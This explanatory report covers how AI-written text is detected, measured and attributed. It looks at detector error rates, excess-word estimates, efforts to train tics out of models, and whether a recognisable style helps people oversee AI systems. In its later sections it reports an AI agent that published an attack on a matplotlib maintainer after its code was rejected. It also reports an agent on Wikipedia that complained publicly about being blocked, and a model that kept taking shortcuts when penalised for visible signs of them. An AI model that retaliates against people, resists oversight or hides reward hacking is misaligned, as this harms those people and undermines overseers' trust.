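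Combining detectors to catch rewrites from every version brings the false positives back. Nakajima and Mizuno also built one detector for each of the 23 versions and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together the detectors caught nearly every rewrite, but 12% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one detector.

Several other kinds of text cause trouble:

- **Short passages.** Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's test lost accuracy below 50 words, though Pangram still did fairly well.
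- **Other languages.** In the study of web pages, Pangram caught 71% of the machine text in languages other than English, about twice as much as the open detector did.
- **Translations and reference lists.** Pangram's own documentation puts machine translations and reference sections outside the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). It also warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs.
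- **Mixed authorship.** *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. The label "AI" was rarely wrong, but counting "mixed" labels as AI use produced many more false positives.

Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written. The two detectors labelled 118 articles differently, and only Pangram labelled 108 of those as machine-written. Nobody knew whether a person or a machine had written each article, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

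Some detectors cope much better than others with text that a "humanizing" tool has disguised.

In 2026 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, used Pangram to reject papers from a track for papers that argue a position, where authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and reports the share that it classifies as machine-written. At the default settings, Pangram flagged every window in 28% of the 969 submissions. The organizers worried that it could flag a window of about 300 words when AI had written only part of it, so they repeated the test with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their windows flagged fell from 43% to 13%.

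The organizers rejected 178 submissions outright. For another 123, they requested evidence such as a version history showing the work before AI edited it. Only 77 of the outright rejections were based on the score alone. The others were based on a somewhat lower score together with other evidence, such as an author's statement that they had not used AI.

NeurIPS also ran two checks for false positives. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference had even half of their windows flagged. The organizers also had a model proofread or lightly edit ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten is too few to show much, since a detector that flags a quarter of such passages would flag none of the ten about one time in 18. A whole paper is a stronger test than one passage, but its windows are not independent evidence, because an author whose style resembles a chatbot's probably writes that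 way throughout.

### Measuring a million texts

Even if a tic is too weak to identify a single text as machine-written, researchers can still use it to estimate how common machine writing is. Suppose people use chatbots for a tenth of all abstracts, and a word appears in 10% of those abstracts and 5% of the rest. Finding the word in one abstract raises the probability of chatbot use only from 10% to 18%.

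In a million abstracts, though, the word would appear about 50,000 times if nobody used chatbots and about 55,000 times if a tenth of the authors did. (Each abstract counts once, however often it repeats the word.) Chance would typically move the total by only about 230, so the extra 5,000 would be unmistakable. The share of assisted abstracts follows from the three rates:

assisted share = (observed rate − human rate) / (assisted rate − human rate)

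In this example, that is (5.5% − 5%) / (10% − 5%), or 10%.

The same formula corrects a detector's total. The detector in the earlier example flagged 14% of texts, and (14% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) gives the true share of 10%, even though a third of the flagged texts were human. But the calculation needs accurate error rates. If the detector flagged 7% of human texts and the analyst assumed 5%, the estimate would be 12%, and collecting more texts would not correct the error.

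Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did this without generating any machine text for comparison. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

The team counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word in each year from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, then subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. "Delves" remained rare but appeared 28 times as often as expected.

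New research topics also make words more common, so the team sorted the words with unusual increases by type. During the pandemic, nearly all were content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. New topics don't explain why biomedical researchers suddenly used "underscore" so much more often.

Kobak and colleagues then calculated the share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 less common style words, which was 13.6 percentage points above the prediction. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "additionally", the gap was 13.4 points. They averaged the two gaps and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. They call this a lower bound because some assisted abstracts contain none of the words.

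The same group later explained, in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), why the true figure was probably much higher. Some assisted abstracts would have contained the words anyway, so they add nothing to the excess. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. That 17-point gap can only have come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. Dividing 17 by 67 gives a minimum of 25% for the share of assisted abstracts.

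They applied this correction to large groups of words, chosen so that almost every assisted text should contain at least one. The estimated share of assisted abstracts was 31% in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, it reached 89% by December 2025.

A single edited paragraph can be enough to count a paper toward that last figure, so it doesn't mean that chatbots wrote 89% of the text. In random passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), the detector Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in only 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers analysed. Part of the difference is probably due to editing that adds a few chatbot words without making a whole passage look machine-written. Pangram also missed many rewritten health abstracts, which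 may explain more of the difference.

### The Pew study of the web

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used an open version of the detector Pangram to check 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

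That snapshot includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date, and those pages may not be typical of the web.

The Pew team also counted some familiar tics on pages from after ChatGPT's release.

| Feature | Uses per 10,000 words, first half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
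| Em dash | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Comma before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| 27 words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "crucial" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

None of these increases could identify a particular page as machine-written, but together they support the detector's finding that machine writing has become more common.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center treats these mostly as errors. Nearly all the pages it flagged in the 2021 snapshots were written by people. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, about one in 11 of the pages it flagged in July 2026 was also written by a person. It flagged only about 1% of pages on government and university sites in early 2026, which is weak evidence of any machine writing there.

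Pew also checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one on 96% of them. Because humans wrote most of the pages, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two detectors flagged similar shares of pages overall but often disagreed about which ones, so Pew warns against treating the result for a single page as conclusive.

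### People who copy the tics or avoid them

The excess-word estimates assume that people's own vocabulary kept following its earlier trend. If people start using chatbot words themselves, the method counts them as chatbot users, so even Kobak and colleagues' lower bound could be too high.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes some evidence of this. Yakura and colleagues found that words chatbots favour became more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. The speakers were not reading a chatbot's text aloud, so they had apparently adopted the words. The paper also found that the style of CHI conference papers had begun to change before their authors could have used chatbots, which makes it harder to predict how people would have written without them.

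Other writers avoid the words. By the same account, Geng and Trotta found that several chatbot words became much less common in papers after people learned to associate them with AI in early 2024, while words less associated with AI, such as "significant," kept becoming more common. In CHI papers, typical chatbot words peaked around 2024 and then became less common. Avoidance makes estimates of chatbot use too low, because an author can delete "delve" and keep the rest of a chatbot's paragraph.

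Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by chatbots. Surveys offer some support for this. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing, which is close to the 77% estimated for full papers that year.

Avoidance also makes individual texts harder to judge. Harvard, the copywriter, now adds slang and exclamation marks to her own writing so that nobody mistakes it for a chatbot's. Some people who do use chatbots leave typos in for the same reason. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he now notices single mistakes in otherwise perfect paragraphs and suspects that the author planted them. If that suspicion spreads, readers could also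 take a genuine typo as a sign of machine writing.

### Non-native writers

Researchers disagree about whether detectors are unfair to people who write English as a second language. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors wrongly flagged these writers more often. One possible reason is that some detectors, including GPTZero, measure how predictable the wording is, and people writing in a second language may keep to common words and phrases. However, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) says that Pangram's May 2026 version has a lower false positive rate on non-native writing than before.

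The near-zero false positive rates in recent tests don't settle how reliably the tics identify machine writing, because many of the human texts were edited or professional work, such as journal abstracts, published novels and the archives of well-known bloggers. A better test would use unedited writing from before ChatGPT by people still learning English, and would report the false positive rate for this group separately.

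Even a detector with no false positives would flag more non-native writers if more of them use chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers show signs of chatbot help, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries. Kobak and colleagues suggest that part of such a gap may exist because native speakers are better at noticing and deleting a chatbot's unnatural words. If so, when two researchers get the same help from a chatbot, a reviewer who judges by style could suspect only the one who is less fluent in English.

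## What remains after known tics are trained out

Skilled readers and detectors both rely on models' writing habits, which developers can change, so they may be less accurate with future models. Claude Opus 5.5 has already lost its best-known tic, the em dash, which makes it possible to check how much else in its writing changed.

### Ways to reduce a tic

The most direct way to remove a tic is to change the reward. If raters' tastes add 0.2 to the score of any answer with the tic, subtracting 0.2 from those answers cancels the effect, and the tic should return to the rate it had before reinforcement learning. A penalty that is slightly too large can make the tic underused. With β at 0.1, subtracting 0.4 instead would reduce a tic found in 1% of the reference model's answers to about 0.14%.

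Developers can also delete or rewrite supervised fine-tuning examples that contain the tic. OpenAI used both methods to reduce its models' references to goblins. Developers can instead pair ordinary answers with rewrites that lack the tic and train the model to prefer the rewrites. The easiest option is an instruction in the prompt, which takes effect at once but depends on the model following it. GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes even when Freeburg banned them in the prompt.

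Someone has to notice that a model overuses a word before a developer can penalize the word or filter it out, so developers are likely to start with the tics that draw the most complaints.

### Antislop

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automated the search for tics to remove. "Slop" is their word for repetitive phrasing. They had each of three open models write 2,000 texts from creative-writing prompts, then listed the words and short phrases that the models overused most compared with human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, partly because the model was writing stories while the human rates for single words came from English in general. Phrases were compared more fairly, with amateur fiction and old books, and Gemma used "heart hammered ribs" (leaving out the small words in between) 1,192 times as often.

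The team's first remedy works while the model is writing. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10*s*)

The strength *s* runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, a banned word's probability falls to a hundredth of what it was. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and "mural" 0.05%. The penalty cuts "tapestry" to about 1%, but it is still 20 times as likely as "mural", so the program allows it. A mild ban therefore mostly affects words that have good substitutes.

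At full strength, going back and resampling removed every listed pattern without lowering the quality scores. But doing this so often cut the model's writing speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

The second remedy trains the ban into the model. Each example stops just before a listed phrase. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the model should become less likely to continue with "Elara" and more likely to continue with "Nadia", "Freya" or another suitable name. For each alternative, training tries to reduce

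*w* × log(1 + exp(*m* − (*y*_alternative − *y*_banned)))

Here *y* is a token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, and *m* is the lead the alternative should have. The weight *w* shrinks to zero as the alternative reaches that lead, so training stops widening the gap between the two scores. Two further penalties keep the model's scores, especially those of other tokens, close to their original values. DPO has no such stopping point and can keep widening the gap, which damages the rest of the model's writing.

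| Version of Gemma | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| New method, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| New method, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The new method also removed 89% of the listed patterns from a Mistral model, but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama became repetitive so easily that the team trained only its output layer.

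Language models gave all the quality scores (GPT-5 for the short texts and Claude Sonnet 4 for the long stories), and they may share the preferences that produced the tics. Paech and colleagues leave human ratings and detection to future work, though they list evading detectors among the possible harms of their method.

The reduction in patterns covers only the phrases on the list. If Gemma had replaced "Elara" with "Freya" in every story, the method would still have scored a complete success. The variety scores, which partially check for such substitutions, barely changed, so Gemma lost thousands of its habitual phrases without gaining a noticeably wider vocabulary.

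### The Graphite studies

The most useful before-and-after comparison for commercial models comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, tells readers to be skeptical of the agency's findings because of its business, but Graphite has released its articles and lists of tells, so anyone can check the counts.

Graphite compared human and machine articles on the same topics. Сизов (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* that the human articles all date from before ChatGPT's release and that the models wrote theirs from summaries of those articles. Every model received the same prompt, which, according to Franzen, contained no instructions to imitate people or avoid known tells. The first study, from September 2026, covered nine models. An update on 1 October added Opus 5.5 and compared all ten on 9,974 topics.

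Graphite counted a word, short phrase or "frame" as a tell if it was common enough and a model used it at least twice as often as the human authors did. A frame is a pattern with a gap of up to three words, such as "why … matters".

The September study found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra tends to use corrections such as "not simply", Claude Opus 5 superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro formal transitions such as "furthermore". Knowing ChatGPT's habits is therefore only of limited help in recognizing Gemini's.

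Tells also change between versions of the same model. Druck found about 3,700 tells in Astra, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 six days after the first study came out. The update shows how unevenly its style had changed:

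| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99% |
| Word-distribution distance from human writing | 0.064 | 0.052 | −19% |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |

New tics have replaced many of the old ones. Opus 5.5 uses "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5 did. It uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human authors and "looking ahead the" 40 times as often. Сизов notes that it now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still writes that something is more than X. It uses the frame "is more than a … it" at 98 times the human rate. If Anthropic trained against the original wording, the model still contrasts one thing with another, in different words.

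The number of tells is a crude measure. "This matters", "why … matters" and "matters most" count as three tells but come from one habit, so Opus 5.5 has far fewer than 2,548 separate habits. The count can also hide progress, because a phrase that falls from 50 times the human rate to three times is still a tell. The human articles are all at least four years old, and if people have since picked up some of the chatbots' phrases, a comparison with current human writing would give lower ratios.

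A model can lose its familiar tics without its vocabulary becoming more human. Both companies' models have almost stopped using em dashes, and Astra uses a set of well-known AI words and phrases 29% less often than the human authors did. But while Claude's overall word choice has moved closer to that of human writing, GPT's distance from it rose by 8%, from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra. Over a longer period, too, Opus 5 is closer to human writing than Opus 4 was, and Astra is further from it than GPT-4.1 was.

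Outsiders can't tell which changes in training were responsible. Druck told Franzen that developers probably have tests for particular habits, but called this a guess. Fable 5.2 shows a similar fall in em dashes, and 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic has not explained it.

### What an em dash indicates now

A simple model shows how far the meaning of an em dash has changed. If dashes occur independently and at a constant rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding at least one is:

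P(at least one dash) = 1 − exp(−dashes per 1,000 words × length in words / 1,000)

A 500-word article has a 77% chance of containing at least one dash at Opus 5's rate (an average of 1.46 per article) and about a 0.7% chance at Opus 5.5's rate (an average of 0.0075).

Opus 5 used the dash about as often as the human authors did, so 77% is also a fair estimate for people. The general rate Goedecke cites for recent English gives an estimate of 71% to 75%.

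Suppose a reader thinks a 500-word article is equally likely to come from a person or from Opus 5.5. Finding an em dash, which is widely seen as a sign of machine writing, cuts the probability that Opus 5.5 wrote it to about 1%, while finding none raises it to about 81%.

Even a moderate preference among raters could cause this reversal in training. In the formula for reward training, lowering the chance of a dash from 77% to 0.7% requires a reward gap of about 0.6 when β is 0.1. Raters would produce that gap if they chose the version without dashes 65% of the time.

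The Poisson model is rough because people punctuate so differently, as the human essays in Freeburg's test showed. Suppose half of all writers never use the dash and the other half use it at twice the average rate. Then only 47% of human articles of this length would contain one. Finding a dash would still cut the probability that Opus 5.5 wrote the article to under 2%, but finding none would raise it only to 65%. Dashes also often come in pairs around an aside, which again leaves more human articles with none. So the presence of a dash is much better evidence here than its absence.

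The rate also depends on the kind of text. IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 used 0.8 dashes per 1,000 words in the chat answers Arena counted. That is over 50 times its rate in Graphite's articles, and it means about a third of 500-word answers would contain a dash. If people used dashes at the same rate in both kinds of text, a dash in such an answer would lower the probability that Opus 5.5 wrote it only from 50% to 30%. A user can also ask for dashes or add them afterwards. And a dash doesn't make it less likely that the text came from one of the many older models that still use dashes freely.

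Readers may continue to treat a tic as a sign of AI for years after models drop it. In May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI after it posted about the tennis player Jannik Sinner, "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, attributes the accusations to the dash, although the sentence also uses a stock contrast ("isn't just"). As more models drop the dash, a larger share of such accusations will fall on people who wrote the text themselves.

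### Editing against a model that learns

Some writers change their style when readers suspect them of using AI, and later models can learn from what they write. In a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) tested whether people could keep finding ways to sound human under those conditions.

The experiment had 21 chains of five people, all native English speakers. Each chain began with a news article of about 200 words written by GPT-5.2. The first person edited it to convince a professor that a human had written it, explained each change, and judged whether the new version was more convincing. The next person received the edited text, was falsely told that a language model had written it, and again had to make it sound more human.

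To simulate a model that learns, Mezeklieva gave GPT-5.2 the previous participant's edits and explanations and told it to edit two other articles in the same way. These edited articles served as the next participant's examples of the model's current style. If one participant had made an article sound human by shortening its sentences, the next participant's examples would have short sentences too.

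All 21 chains reached the fifth round, though a chain would have ended early if two people in a row had judged their own edits unsuccessful. Only five of the 105 participants reported failure, and three of those had changed nothing. Four of the five failures came in the last two rounds, so the task may have been getting harder.

The texts' vocabulary narrowed steadily. Mezeklieva measured it with MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words in a stretch of text before the share of different words falls to 72%. MTLD fell by about 10 per round, or about 42 from the first round to the fifth. Many participants said they chose simpler words or shortened sentences. Sentence structure, measured by the distance between grammatically linked words, showed no trend. Errors became somewhat more common in the first two rounds and then levelled off, but the overall rise was not statistically significant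 after correction for multiple tests.

Participants judged their own success just after working on the text, which probably made them generous. No independent reader or detector checked whether the edits made the articles seem more human. The simulated model learned from only one person's edits at a time, through its prompt, while a real model learns from vast amounts of text. The experiment also had no comparison group that edited for some other purpose, so it can't show that trying to sound human caused the narrowing, since five rounds of any editing might simplify an article.

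Even so, people who avoid AI words to escape suspicion may end up with a smaller vocabulary, and they may be avoiding the wrong words. Mezeklieva points out that people still associate "delve" with chatbots, although newer models overuse it less.

### Which signal goes first

The tells that readers recognize are disappearing faster than the ones software can measure. Graphite tracked 11 familiar features separately, and their combined power to distinguish Claude from human writers fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. The total number of tells fell by 32%, from 3,746 to 2,548. The Claude figures alone are not conclusive, because these are different kinds of measure and the familiar features weakened by only 6% in the latest release. The evidence is clearer for GPT. Astra uses the well-known tells less often than people did, but it has slightly more tells in total than its predecessor,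 and its word choice is further from human writing.

Software can draw on thousands of small differences that no reader would notice. One program was 97% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a text. The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Suppose a text contains 50 phrases that each multiply the odds of machine authorship by 1.2. If the phrases were independent, which real phrases are not, together they would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If the developer removed the five best-known phrases, the other 45 would still multiply the odds by about 3,700, but a reader who knew only those five would not recognize any of the remaining evidence.

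The evidence that detection software relies on can disappear too. Pangram missed most of the excerpts written by a model fine-tuned on a single author's books, but that fine-tuning changed far more of the model's style than a list of banned phrases would. Opus 5.5's smaller distance from human writing suggests that ordinary updates can also weaken this evidence, at least for Claude. A direct test would be to run one detector on the articles by Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that Graphite has released. If it caught both models equally often, the loss of the em dash would have removed a clue for readers while barely affecting detection by software.

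## Whether a recognizable style helps people oversee AI

A recognizable style could also help people oversee AI systems, but how much it helps depends on who is overseeing them. Editors and platforms want to notice undisclosed AI-written text, including text from AI agents, programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. Developers want to find faults in training, and a strange word can be a sign of one. Outsiders may want to know which model wrote a text, or whether one company trained its model on the answers of another company's model.

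### An agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for bets about the distant future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the article "a competent summary" that could have passed a casual review. But volunteer patrollers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognized the writing as AI-generated. When they raised this with the account, it replied that it was an agent built with Claude, and it added a notice to its user page. An editor then blocked it.

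The agent's prose revealed that it was an AI. Its behaviour might not have, because it edited at a human pace and Wikipedia's editors usually worry about bots that edit very fast or in great volume.

Style showed only that a model had written the text, though. A person pasting in a chatbot's answers could have produced the same article, and the editors learned about the agent from the account. Some still wondered whether a person was playing a joke on them. The agent named its supposed operator, but the editors couldn't easily confirm this. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the operator later came forward and said he "might have suggested" the blog posts in which the agent complained about its treatment, so even this apparently spontaneous protest may have been his idea.

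People can know they are dealing with an AI without knowing who owns it, which may be the most urgent question. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, describes rejecting code from an agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026. The agent then published an attack on the volunteer's character. Nobody needed stylistic clues to see that MJ Rathbun was an AI, but the maintainer didn't know who owned it, and its prose could not have revealed this.

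Still, agents make early detection more valuable because, unlike a careless person, they don't have to stop and sleep. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's stricter rules on AI text, points out in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

Style can also direct people to the articles that most need checking. Wiki Education, which helps students write for Wikipedia, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles created through its work since 2022, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing those 178. Reviewing all 3,078 at that pace would have taken almost a year and a half.

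Most websites have no patrollers. 김 (2026) reports in *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다* that 1,722 people in a simulation by the security company Surfshark recognized only about 40% of AI-written social media comments. Friendly comments were harder to spot than hostile ones. Comments are much shorter than encyclopedia articles, so they have less room for tics, and few people check them against a list of signs.

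### Goblins as a symptom

An OpenAI model's habit of mentioning goblins is the best evidence that a tic can help a developer. According to OpenAI, a fault in a model usually shows up as a worse test result or a sudden jump in a training measurement, which points to a particular change. The goblin habit developed gradually, without either sign. People noticed the word and traced it to a reward that was meant for one personality but was changing the model's answers everywhere.

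The word "goblin" was a good clue because hardly any question calls for it, so the subject of the conversation couldn't explain the increase. If the same reward had favoured "important", the rise would have been hard to separate from ordinary changes in what people ask about.

Rewards can also spread traits that a search for a single word would not reveal. Suppose a developer rewards a "supportive" personality for warmth, and the reward happens to favour agreeing with the user. The model might then agree too readily under every personality. If the reward also favoured an odd phrase, such as "your inner lighthouse", that phrase could lead someone to the more serious fault. This example is invented, and OpenAI did not report that the Nerdy reward spread anything worse than mentions of creatures. But it shows why a developer should find out where a harmless tic came from before removing it.

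OpenAI both fixed the cause and suppressed the word. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI gave to Codex, which bans mentions of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction keeps goblins out of Codex's answers but doesn't change the model, so they would return if someone removed it or if another product used the model without it.

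The remedies also differ in what a developer can learn from the goblin count afterwards.

| Remedy | What happens to the cause | What a low goblin count then indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the faulty reward | Gone from later training | The repair probably worked |
| Filter creature words out of training examples | The reward remains, but these examples no longer pass the habit on | The filter may be working, whatever the reward does |
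| Penalize creature words in training | The reward remains, with a penalty offsetting it | The penalty is working |
| Ban creature words in the prompt | The reward and the trained habit both remain | The model is following the instruction |

OpenAI used all of these except the penalty. Because it removed the reward and filtered the examples at the same time, the absence of goblins in a later model would not be enough to tell which step had worked. A more direct test would use the new rewards to score pairs of answers, one with creatures and one without. If the rewards no longer favoured the answers with creatures, the fault in the rewards would be fixed, regardless of how often the model still mentioned them.

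*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a parallel from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which penalizing visible signs of shortcuts during training did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

The goblins also show how easily people can overlook a symptom. OpenAI noticed the first increase months before it found the cause. The diagnosis required access to the rewards and to answers from training, so users could complain about goblins but couldn't have discovered why the model mentioned them so often.

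One success also does not show how often investigating a tic reveals a fault worth finding. Researchers have studied "delve" for years without tracing it to a particular reward. A company that investigated every overused phrase might mostly find that raters mildly preferred those phrases, which would explain its model's style but reveal no wider problem.

### Naming the model behind a text

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of whether style identifies a particular model, and is the source of the 97% figure that Carnegie Mellon University publicized. The team gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. Random guessing would be right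 20% of the time.

They then altered the answers to find out where the evidence lay.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

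The model could still be identified most of the time after the words in its text were scrambled, so much of the evidence is in how often each model uses particular words, including very ordinary ones. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models.

The results for paraphrases suggest that models also differ in what they include. ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude's were shorter and more direct, and a paraphrase keeps much of that difference. A summary removes more of the detail, which would explain the larger drop in accuracy.

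But Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, using thousands of answers rewritten the same way. An investigator with one suspicious paraphrase usually wouldn't know which tool produced it, or have thousands of similar examples. The 91.4% therefore shows that evidence survives a paraphrase, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would find it.

Accuracy also falls when the candidates are closely related. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model had written a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Style may therefore identify the company whose model wrote a text without identifying the specific model.

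A more serious problem is that the classifier can only choose among the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Yet a classifier trained on both could tell the two apart 97.7% of the time, so the first result shows only which of the available models Grok resembled most. Anyone investigating a text from an unfamiliar model could likewise get a confident but wrong answer.

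### Tracing a model's training data

Developers often train models on answers from other models. Sun and colleagues tested whether this passes on style. They fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

They also did the reverse, fine-tuning Llama and Gemma base models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Training on another model's answers can thus leave a strong stylistic trace. It is harder to work out why two models write alike.

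The dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek shows why. In January 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). In March the detection company Copyleaks reported that 74.2% of the texts by DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's style (Aimuengheuwa, 2025, *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI’s Model?*).

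Copyleaks had three classifiers examine each text and named a source only if all three agreed. Digital Journal gives the method's precision as 99.88%, meaning that when it named a model in testing, it was almost always right. But all three classifiers had learned from the same four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. Requiring agreement screens out mistakes that only one or two classifiers make, but if DeepSeek had developed a style of its own that happened to be closest to OpenAI's, all three could wrongly attribute its text to OpenAI.

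Other comparisons gave conflicting answers:

- Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, found DeepSeek's output most similar to that of Gemini and Claude.
- In Sun and colleagues' test, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest of the ten pairs to tell apart, but the classifier was still right 97.2% of the time.
- When Sun and colleagues left DeepSeek out of training and added Microsoft's Phi-4, the classifier attributed 76% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4. By the reasoning used against DeepSeek, that would make Microsoft's model the likely source.

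Phi-4 also complicates Copyleaks's study, which found that 99.3% of Phi-4's texts matched none of the models its classifiers were trained to recognize. Aimuengheuwa reports this as independence from other models, but Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Copyleaks's classifiers could leave a text unattributed, while Sun and colleagues' had to pick a model. But Phi-4's developers trained it on a great deal of machine-written text, so the lack of a match is poor evidence that a model learned nothing from others.

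A model could resemble ChatGPT even if its developer never deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers deny that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accept that its base model learned from a web that already contained AI-generated text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) includes an exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 said it was ChatGPT. Web data could explain that too, because many web pages quote ChatGPT introducing itself.

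A calculation shows what is missing from the stylistic case. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a company did or did not copy ChatGPT's answers. If 90% of models that copied would resemble ChatGPT, and so would 60% of those that didn't, finding a resemblance raises the probability of copying only to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

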